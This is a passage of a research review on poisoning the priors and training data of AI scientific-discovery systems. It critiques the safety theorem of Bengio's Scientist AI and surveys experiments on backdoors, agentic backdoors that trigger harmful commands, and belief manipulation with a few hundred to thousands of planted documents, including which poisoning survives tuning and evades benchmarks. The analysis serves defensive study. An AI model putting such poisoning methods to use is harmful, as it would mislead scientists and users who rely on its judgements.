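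Philosophers handle unlisted theories with a *catch-all* hypothesis, the claim that none of the listed theories is true. It reserves some prior weight for ideas nobody has had yet, and each new theory takes its prior from that share. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions, so the likelihood it gives the data is a matter of judgment and the marginal likelihood has no exact value. If the same language model made that judgment, planted text could influence it too. Asking people or unrelated programs for more candidates seems a more dependable remedy, because data can support a theory once it is listed, whatever its source, and even a heavily reduced prior sets it back by only a limited number of bits.

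## Theory: what the safety argument for Scientist AI assumes about its prior and data

The discovery systems described so far take their priors from general-purpose language models. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio instead wants to train a predictor from scratch to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. His design, *Scientist AI*, is meant to be safe because the predictor would report honest probabilities and have no goals of its own. The formal argument for its safety depends on several assumptions about the prior and the data, and planted text could make some of them false.

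### From a prior over theories to a safety theorem

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposes an AI that would keep track of every plausible theory instead of settling on one. A theory described in $L$ bits has a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, as in Solomonoff's predictor, and the data then eliminate most theories. The AI rejects an action if, for any single theory, the joint probability of that theory and major harm exceeds a threshold.

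Promoting a rival theory would be a fairly hard way to defeat this veto. In the lake example, giving half of the prior to the mine theory cut the oxygen theory's posterior from 90% to 45%. If the oxygen theory predicted that some action would kill the remaining fish, the AI would still reject the action, because 45% is far above any cautious threshold. Bengio worries less about false theories in the posterior than about missing ones, because a false theory mainly makes the AI too cautious. But the veto does not protect a scientist who wants to know which theory is right.

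Bengio assumes that the training data are genuine and not consistently wrong, because otherwise the posterior could favor completely false conclusions. He also expects existing human theories to start with an advantage over new ones, because the AI could describe them briefly by citing a paper or an encyclopedia entry. Suppose a theory takes 300 bits to state in full. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, so publication alone would multiply the theory's prior by $2^{273}$. Published rivals would get the same increase, but a planted paper could give it to an invented theory too. Bengio relies on the data to remove bad theories, such as the conspiracy theories found across much of the internet. That should work when a theory contradicts the data, but not when someone has designed it to fit them, as with the theory built around twenty known results in the previous section.

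LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, released a formal version of the design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a *Predictor*, $Q$, which takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. Training pushes $Q$ towards the posterior $P_n$, the prior $P_0$ conditioned on a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations.

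The prior should be broad and "epistemically neutral". Bengio and colleagues give the example of a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and they require it to give every model in the class some weight. The dataset must reveal more about the world as it grows, and it must not have been built to make the deployed Predictor cause a particular effect. Training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people see its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the forecast come true.

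The formal version of this last condition is called *consequence-invariance*. It concerns relabellings of future events that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails for all future tosses of a fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the questions in this way does not change its answers. It therefore cannot favour one of two futures that the prior treats alike. But if planted text had made the prior favour one of them, swapping the two would change the prior, and the condition would not apply. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition provides neutrality only "up to the evenness of the prior". They prove that the exact posterior is always consequence-invariant, and the proof works for any prior, including a poisoned one.

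### Why the theorem cannot detect a poisoned prior

The safety theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and the other is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first number is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance, independently of the rest, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. (They use this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.)

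A poisoned posterior could produce coordinated mistakes without any such coincidence. If planted text has raised the probability of a false theory, every answer that depends on the theory will be wrong in a related way, and accurate training will reproduce these errors.

The theorem doesn't count such a Predictor as dangerous, because it measures danger with the same posterior that serves as the training target. For a given harm, the danger score of a Predictor is

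$$\left[\operatorname{logit} P_n(\text{harm} \mid \text{guarded release}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(\text{harm} \mid \text{no answers})\right]_+$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and the bracket replaces negative values with zero. In "guarded release", a *guardrail* uses the Predictor's own harm estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The Predictor counts as dangerous if its score exceeds a second threshold.

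Suppose only one answer matters, and the untampered posterior gives the harm a probability of 10% if the answer is released and 1% if it isn't. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds by 2.4, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds it. Now suppose planted text changes these probabilities to 1.2% and 1%. The log-odds rise by only 0.18, so the guardrail releases the answer, and the danger score is also 0.18. Anyone who knew the real risk would call this Predictor dangerous, but the theorem uses no information from outside the posterior. Its proof sorts Predictors by training loss, bounds the dangerous share at each level and sums the results. Each of these steps works equally well for a poisoned posterior.

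The wider safety argument also requires the exact posterior to have an acceptable danger score, which the theorem does not establish. A posterior that underestimates a harm meets this requirement more easily than an accurate one.

Bengio and colleagues promise safety only relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world, and they list a neutral prior and dataset among the ingredients of the full safety case. They call it "a separate concern" that "the prior $P_0$ or the data-collection process might themselves be engineered" to steer deployment towards harm. They think data with this effect would be difficult to select deliberately and very unlikely to arise by accident, but they leave such attacks out of the analysis.

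They do offer one reason to expect that some bad posteriors would be noticeable. If the best explanation of the data involved a malicious agent, asking the Predictor for its explanations would reveal this, and the Predictor would assign a high probability to the harms the agent would cause. This seems right, but a false theory about why fish die involves no malicious agent, so neither sign would appear.

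### When a corpus is the prior and when it is data

Scientist AI would start from random weights instead of a pretrained language model, and documents would enter through the dataset $D_n$. It might seem that planted text could then affect only the data and never the prior, but the distinction depends on where the calculation starts. If $D_1$ is the corpus and $D_2$ is a later set of measurements, the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after both is

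$$p(h \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(h)\,p(D_1 \mid h)\,p(D_2 \mid h, D_1)$$

The first two factors, rescaled to sum to one over all hypotheses, give the posterior given the corpus, which is also the prior for the measurements. A biologist might ask the trained Predictor how plausible a hypothesis is and then run an experiment to test it. If the corpus is poisoned, so is her prior, and the poisoning can be as hard to notice from the overall fit as the contamination of the priors in the previous section.

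Still, a system that treats the corpus as data can compare how probable the documents would be if the hypothesis were true, $p(D_1 \mid h)$, with how probable they would be if it were false. A language model doesn't make this comparison when it scores a sentence. If people would have been just as likely to write the documents either way, the documents don't make the hypothesis more probable.

The equation also shows how a system could count the same evidence twice. In the cancer-cell example, the prior odds were 1 to 4 and the slow growth multiplied them by 6. If the corpus already contained a paper reporting that result, the prior odds might already be 6 to 4, and multiplying by 6 again would give 36 to 4. The probability that the cells need the gene would then be 90% instead of 60%. Someone could exploit this error without writing anything false by planting several accounts of a real but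 weak experiment. The factor $p(D_2 \mid h, D_1)$ prevents the error because a result already in the corpus does not change the odds a second time.

A corpus can also affect how a model weighs evidence, in addition to raising or lowering the probability of a theory. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that earlier observations and existing knowledge can inform a statistical model without reducing to a single prior, and that the choice of a data model is itself a form of prior information. In Scientist AI, text about journals and past frauds would affect how much weight the Predictor gives to later reports. Planted text could therefore build a source's reputation before that source says anything about the theory in question.

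The random start may also be less of a safeguard in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments fine-tuning a pretrained model on their kind of data could provide evidence about the design. Limited training could leave traces of the model's original corpus, although perfect training would remove them because only one Predictor has zero loss. Some program also has to interpret the documents before training, and if it were a language model, its corpus would matter too.

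### Recording who said what

The main defence against planted text is *contextualization*, which means recording a text as "source S claimed X" and leaving X open. Bengio and colleagues sort records into two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a *communication act*, stored with its source, venue and date. The Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would enter the data as something the society stated in 2025. Whether the Earth does so is a *latent variable*, an unobserved fact whose probability the Predictor estimates.

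A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might account for the data. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates. This partly addresses a language model's failure to propose some theories, since a single honest document would be enough to make a theory a candidate. Planted theories would also become candidates, but the data can then count against them.

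Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, consider an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would repeat the claim, and each new copy would make the problem harder to fix. They write that a contextualized dataset "has no such issue", because the copies would only improve the Predictor's understanding of the people who make the claim. This is too strong as a general statement, because most of the Predictor's data outside mathematics and formal science would be communication acts, and it has to treat reports as evidence to learn much from them. The flat Earth is also an easy case, since a vast number of other observations contradict it. There might be no evidence against a planted claim about an obscure protein, and the Predictor's answer would then depend on how it explained the reports.

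### Many reports or one campaign

Suppose 250 planted texts support a claim. (Experiments covered in the next section installed backdoors with about this many.) Suppose also that the Predictor treats each text as weak evidence, 1.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If it treats the texts as independent, they multiply the odds on the claim by

$$1.1^{250} \approx 2 \times 10^{10}$$

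A claim with a prior probability of one in a million would end up almost certain. Contextualization alone doesn't prevent this, because all 250 records can correctly state who said what and the Predictor can still go wrong by multiplying the weight of their evidence together.

The result is very different if the Predictor considers that one campaign may have produced all the texts. Let $c$ be the probability that such a campaign exists, and let $a$ be the probability that it would produce these texts, whether or not the claim is true. Without a campaign, honest reporting would produce them with probability $r_1$ if the claim is true and $r_0$ if it is false. The texts then multiply the odds by

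$$\frac{c\,a + (1-c)\,r_1}{c\,a + (1-c)\,r_0}$$

Suppose the campaign would be at least as likely to produce the texts as honest reporting of a true claim would be, so that $a \ge r_1$. The numerator is a weighted average of $a$ and $r_1$, so it is at most $a$, and the denominator is at least $c\,a$. The factor is therefore at most $1/c$, however many texts there are and however strong each would be as evidence on its own.

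The table shows the effect on a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

| Probability of a campaign | Maximum factor | Maximum posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent reports) | 2 × 10¹⁰ | over 99.9999% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% |

The factor can be much lower than the maximum. If $c$ is 1% and a campaign would be a thousand times as likely as honest reporting to produce these particular texts, perhaps because the texts share odd phrases, all 250 together multiply the odds by only about 1.1, the same factor as a single text when the Predictor treated them as independent. But if the texts look so natural that honest reporting would be a thousand times as likely as a campaign to produce them, the condition $a \ge r_1$ fails and the factor rises to about 99,000.

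Much therefore depends on $c$, and a neutral prior could set it far too low. Under a prior based on description length, if including a campaign adds 20 bits to the description of a causal model, that model starts with about a millionth of the weight of the model without one. The rest of the corpus should partly correct this, since it will contain accounts of real campaigns from which the Predictor can learn how common they are. But Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become the Predictor's main explanations, because one fact can explain why many people in different places say the same thing. A planted consensus would produce the same pattern, so the Predictor would have to take into account that a single organiser can explain it equally well.

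The Predictor would also have to account for the possibility that one organiser is behind texts that appear unrelated. Suppose the 250 texts come in five batches of 50, and the Predictor assigns each batch a separate 1% probability of coming from a campaign. If a campaign and honest reporting of a true claim would be equally likely to produce each batch, each batch multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 54, and all five together multiply them by about 470 million. If the Predictor instead assigns a 1% probability to one organiser being behind all five batches, the texts together can again multiply the odds by no more than 100.

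The drawback is that the limit also applies to true claims. If 250 laboratories independently reported a surprising effect, and the Predictor assigned the same probability to those reports under a campaign as under a real effect, the reports could multiply the odds of the effect by at most $1/c$. Measurements recorded as factual observations would escape the limit, so the distinction between claims and factual observations is very important.

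### Weak points and criticisms

A planted record that passed for a factual observation would do far more damage than one recorded as a claim, because the Predictor conditions on factual observations as true. Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization may make occasional errors, and they recommend checking data quality and making the Predictor's answers more cautious. But their own examples suggest that the boundary between facts and claims is hard to enforce. They reserve factual status for measurements, computations and proofs, yet give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual statement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as another. Both are true, but they are conclusions that somebody judged to be settled, and a program would have to make many such judgments about less familiar science. It would also have to treat a table of results in a journal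 article as only a claim if the results were made up.

Some evidence suggests that models can use source labels. In an experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. Other training examples, with no source attached, agreed with one outlet more often than with the other. After fine-tuning, the model gave the more reliable outlet's answers in every condition. However, the training data gave both outlets a track record, and a poisoning campaign could publish under names that have none. Standard pretraining makes the task harder still. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, language models usually learn from documents without source information and have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

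Labels can also fail when they are clear. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on synthetic documents that opened by stating that they were false. The models still absorbed many of the claims, and the warnings weakened belief only in egregious falsehoods. Even a preamble that listed exactly which statements were false did not help. This is not a direct test of contextualization, because those models learned by predicting text and Scientist AI would use a different training objective. But it shows that a model can train on accurate labels without using them as intended, and LawZero will need to check for this in its own system.

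Bengio and colleagues claim only that contextualization "partially mitigates" data poisoning. They do not rule out attacks that systematically alter the training data or target the contextualizing program. They have specified what this program must achieve but have not published a finished algorithm, and their accuracy results apply as data and computing power grow without limit. Development is continuing, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Researchers could run a useful early test by adding a known number of false reports of one claim to a small dataset and checking whether these reports multiply the Predictor's odds on the claim by more than $1/c$.

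One objection critics raise to the neutral prior is that description length depends on the language in which the theories are written, and nobody has said which language Scientist AI would use. A language that suited one theory would raise that theory's prior. If the designers built the language from concepts common in the scientific literature, planted papers could affect the prior $P_0$ as well as the data.

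Another objection is that passive observation cannot always determine what causes what. Bengio noted in 2024 that several causal models can remain compatible with even infinite observational data. He proposes keeping them all in the posterior, which avoids false certainty but leaves their relative odds as the prior set them. Only an experiment that intervenes in the world could then correct odds set by a poisoned prior. The Predictor doesn't run experiments, so people or separate software would have to choose which ones to run, perhaps using the Predictor's own probabilities.

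## Training experiments: how many planted documents change a model

The figure of 250 planted texts comes from what still seems to be the largest published experiment on poisoning during pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and found that 250 documents could install a backdoor at every model size they tried. That number can't be assumed to hold for scientific claims, because ordinary text usually competes with a planted claim but did not compete with their backdoor. Experiments on claims have had different results.

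### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

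They measured gibberish by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 200 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1 in 200. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, where the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

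The pattern also held for a different behaviour, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues planted it by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the training text from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. In fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

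Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not put the models they had trained from scratch through realistic post-training. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text. Training the Pythia model to answer German questions in English nearly removed it, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. That training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer could not do without knowing which scientific theory someone had promoted.

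Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answer the question about complexity in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including planted documents meant to make an AI agent run a harmful command when it met a trigger, and then gave the models ordinary post-training. With 2,500 planted documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, the figure was 20%. These numbers are rough, because each comes from a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse than the one with 2,500. Still, the 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and they had almost no effect on this harder task.

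### Why a disputed claim should need more documents

No clean document contains the trigger, so the model learns what follows it only from the planted documents, however much clean text is added. If the planted documents instead make a claim about why fish die in a lake, the corpus also contains documents that answer the same question differently.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages that explain the fish deaths. Ninety blame a lack of oxygen, nine blame the mine and one blames a virus. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would give the three theories the priors from the earlier example, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Now add 100 planted passages that blame the virus. It has 101 of the 200 passages, or 50.5%, which is exactly the contaminated prior with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. In general, with $n$ planted passages and $m$ clean ones on the same question,

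$$\varepsilon = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

So for a model of this kind, $\varepsilon$ is the planted share of the text *on that question*, which can be large even when the planted share of the whole corpus is tiny. If the corpus and the number of clean passages about the lake both grow tenfold, the same 100 planted passages give an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.09, and the virus theory's prior is 10%. For a trigger, $m$ stays at zero however large the corpus becomes, so $\varepsilon$ stays at 1.

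Real models come fairly close to matching frequencies in at least one controlled setting. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 48.8% of the text probability, practically an even split. When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59.0%. Planted documents that all promote one theory resemble the consistent rule much more than they resemble random mistakes, so a model would probably not discount them as it discounts scattered errors. (In another of Krestnikov's experiments, the correct answer did beat a single consistent rule, with 55.6%,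 and he has no measured explanation for this.)

Some passages also influence a model more than others, so counting them is too simple. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes and reproduce its claims more often. This preference was stronger in larger models. They suggest that models favour features associated with texts that agree with most of the data. A planted document that looks like a journal article might therefore influence a model more than a forum comment making the same claim.

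The frequency model also suggests that a small campaign could succeed on a topic with little or no existing text, such as an obscure protein or a mechanism that someone has just invented and named. For such a claim $m$ is close to zero, which makes the case partly resemble a trigger. Unlike a trigger, a new mechanism would still have to compete for prior weight with established explanations of the same observations.

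### From backdoors to beliefs

Belief manipulation is closer to the problem of a poisoned prior because researchers usually measure it by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of two rival statements. Ellis's method scores written hypotheses in much the same way.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to try this by poisoning a pretraining corpus. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. The planted texts were dialogues in which an assistant always gave the same answer to a given comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer. Another fifty were about facts, and their planted answers were always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. After post-training on clean data, the poisoned models still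 preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

But even 0.1% is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if Zhang and colleagues divided them evenly. They tested lower rates only for an attack that used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish. That attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, but this is little evidence of the rate needed to change a model's beliefs.

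Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the lower poisoning rates in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The training data for each poisoned model included passages favouring one company over a competitor: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, planted 40 of them repeatedly and kept 20 for testing. They tested whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%.

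The clean 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5%, and a model of the same size with 0.001% of its training tokens planted scored 63.7%. At 40 training tokens per parameter, each model saw 52 billion tokens, so the planted share was 520,000 tokens. The question-and-answer pairs that Graf and colleagues used to study web filtering averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the planted passages were about as long, the corpus contained roughly 10,000 of them, with each of the 40 originals appearing about 260 times.

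Ten thousand passages is about 40 times the number of documents in the headline result of Souly and colleagues, but the number of tokens is similar because Souly's documents were much longer. It is unclear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters. Each of Souly's documents showed the model one example of gibberish following a trigger, while 10,000 short passages state a preference at least 10,000 times. A long article that repeated a claim in many ways might have as much effect as dozens of short comments, but Graf and colleagues didn't test articles.

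A score of 63.7% also doesn't measure how strongly the model favours each answer, because it counts only which answer wins. Calculating posterior odds requires the size of the difference. If the log-odds between the two answers vary from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 bits, moving from 52.5% to 63.7% would take an average shift of about 0.9 bits, which nearly doubles the odds. The 3 bits are a guess, and the estimated shift is proportional to them. On that guess, the effect is much smaller than the 6.7 bits that separated the poisoned and clean priors in the lake example, but it would still change which of two almost equally probable theories came out ahead. Graf and colleagues could settle this by reporting the average difference in log probability from their existing models.

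### A fixed number or a fixed share

Developers of large models need to know whether these effects depend on the number of planted passages or on their share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues report their results by share, but multiplying each share by the size of the corpus gives the number of planted tokens. The table lists ten of their fifteen poisoned settings in order of planted tokens. The shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

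| Planted tokens | Model size | Share of corpus | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
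| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the shift follows the number of planted tokens much more closely than their share of the training text. At a constant share of 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. With roughly 270,000 planted tokens, the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models shifted by similar amounts, although the second was trained on eleven times as much clean text. In the one comparison that points the other way, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted less with 520,000 planted tokens than the 150-million-parameter model did with 600,000, which could be due to dilution or noise.

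This seems to support a fixed number of planted documents, even for beliefs, and to conflict with the argument about competing text, because the larger corpora should have contained more clean text about Boeing and Airbus, which should have weakened the effect of the planted passages. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each passage, which offset the dilution. Model size and corpus size rose together in these experiments, so the results can't separate their effects. Another possible explanation is that the web contains few sentences that directly compare, say, the comfort of Citroëns and Renaults. The clean models all scored between 52% and 56%, so their corpora had left the question fairly open. Scientific claims that much of the literature contradicts would be a harder test. Zhang and colleagues did change models' answers to questions like the height of Everest,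 but only with far more planted text.

The shift also levels off at about 20 points. In the largest model, a hundred times as many tokens raised the score only from 63.7% to 71.5%. Clean text might be limiting the shift, but the model may instead have had nothing new left to learn from the 40 planted passages, since each appeared about 26,000 times at the highest rate. More varied passages might produce a larger shift.

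About 10,000 short passages might produce the same shift in a model trained on 10 trillion tokens if the number of passages determines the effect, but it would take about 2 million if their share of the corpus does. Nobody seems to have published a belief-manipulation experiment on a corpus anywhere near that size. The frequency model suggests that which of the two matters will vary with how much else people have written about the claim.

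Fine-tuning experiments give the most direct count of documents per belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. These runs took place after pretraining and used only this kind of document, so the numbers do not carry over to documents scattered through a web-sized corpus.

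### What remains after instruction tuning

Because most users never see a model as it comes out of pretraining, Graf and colleagues trained each of their models further on clean conversations and safety examples. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poisoning, the shift fell from 11.2 points to 2.3. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the two lower rates, the smallest kept about 60% and the two largest between 13% and 21%. When the planted passages had no labels marking a question and an answer, which makes them harder to filter out, the largest model kept none of the effect. The test had only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of two or three points amounts to one or two answers, and the effect remaining in the larger models may be partly noise.

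How much this matters for a discovery system depends on where its prior comes from. Ellis scored hypotheses with CodeGen, a model that had no instruction tuning, so the larger shift is the relevant one for a design like his. AutoDiscovery asks a model questions and counts the answers, so the smaller shift is a better guide for it. Tuning may also mostly change how a model answers in conversation and leave the planted association in place elsewhere. Graf and colleagues tested the tuned models only in a chat format, so their results do not rule this out.

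It is also unclear whether larger models are safer after tuning. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to their backdoor. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and their more effective kind of trigger, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9% in a 1.7-billion one and 92.7% in a 4-billion one, all after three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor barely showed before post-training, because the models had not yet learned to act as agents. Documents that stated the association as a fact also survived much better than sample dialogues that demonstrated it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way without correcting a belief. If they are right, a planted scientific claim might last better than the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted entirely through questions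 and answers. But Hu and colleagues tested a fixed response to a trigger, which clean training rarely affects.

### When clean data makes poisoning stronger

In the experiments described so far, clean text has either weakened the poisoning or made no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the poisoning works only when clean text is added. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if a copy of the same model produced it. A fresh copy fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model gave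 German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced an effect of 4% at most. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

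Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the German, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. If $a$ is the effect of the task and $b$ the effect of the name, the poisoned examples show only that $a + b = 1$, not how the effect is split, and the model tends to associate the German with the task. The clean examples have the task but neither the name nor the German, so $a = 0$ and therefore $b = 1$.

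The effect isn't limited to numbers or to copies of the same model. In another experiment, the poisoned examples attached 19th-century bird names to Michael, and the trait was writing like someone from that century. With 600 poisoned examples, adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the same experiment on another small model, Gemma 3 4B, cutting them from 600 to 100 while keeping the total amount of training data the same lowered the rate to 7.7%.

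This result doesn't directly apply to a prior, because belief manipulation has no trigger, and removing the trigger from the poisoned lists eliminated the German answers. The closest counterpart would be a planted theory with a distinctive name. The rest of the scientific literature would then supply much similar text without that name, and this contrast might help a model attach the planted claims to the name, though nobody has tested this. The experiments do show that testing suspicious documents for harm by training a model on them alone can badly underestimate their effect in a larger dataset.

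### Why benchmark scores do not change

The experiment closest to planting a scientific claim comes from medicine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used public corpus, by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors, which NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, describes as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. The attack needed no trigger, and the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

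Some topics are probably much easier to target than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. If planted documents compete with other text on the same topic, the same number of them should move a model further on a rarely mentioned drug than on blood pressure.

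The benchmark scores are unchanged partly because a few hundred exam questions are unlikely to include the planted claim. Theory also gives a reason to expect little damage elsewhere. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) consider a model trained on a corpus of which a share $\varepsilon$ is poisoned. They prove that, under smooth conditions, the model's parameters move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while its loss (prediction error) on clean text rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. This is because training on clean text has already minimized that loss, and small movements near a minimum barely change it.

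The odds between two rival statements aren't at a minimum, so the same small movement of the parameters can change them in proportion to the planted share, $\varepsilon$, while the damage to general quality is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001%, or $10^{-5}$, then $\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{-10}$. The constants in front of these terms could differ enormously, but as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the damage to general quality shrinks much faster than the change in the odds.

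Real training doesn't fully meet the smooth conditions. In Halder and colleagues' runs, the loss of quality followed a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and length of training. They also used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. Still, general quality is the only outcome here that clearly depends on the share of poisoned text, so an overall drop in quality is less likely to reveal a fixed number of planted documents in a larger corpus.

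Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content in their tests. The check works because medicine has already settled many of the questions people ask. Such a database would have no entry for a hypothesis that scientists are still testing.

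## Training experiments: how far a planted claim spreads into other judgements

A discovery system usually needs a language model to weigh a claim against rivals rather than recite it, often in wording that no planted document used, and sometimes to rely on the claim when judging a different question. Most poisoning experiments check only whether the model prefers the planted answer to a direct question. A few also test how much the planted claim affects the model's other judgements, and their results disagree.

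### From a false answer to a wrong decision

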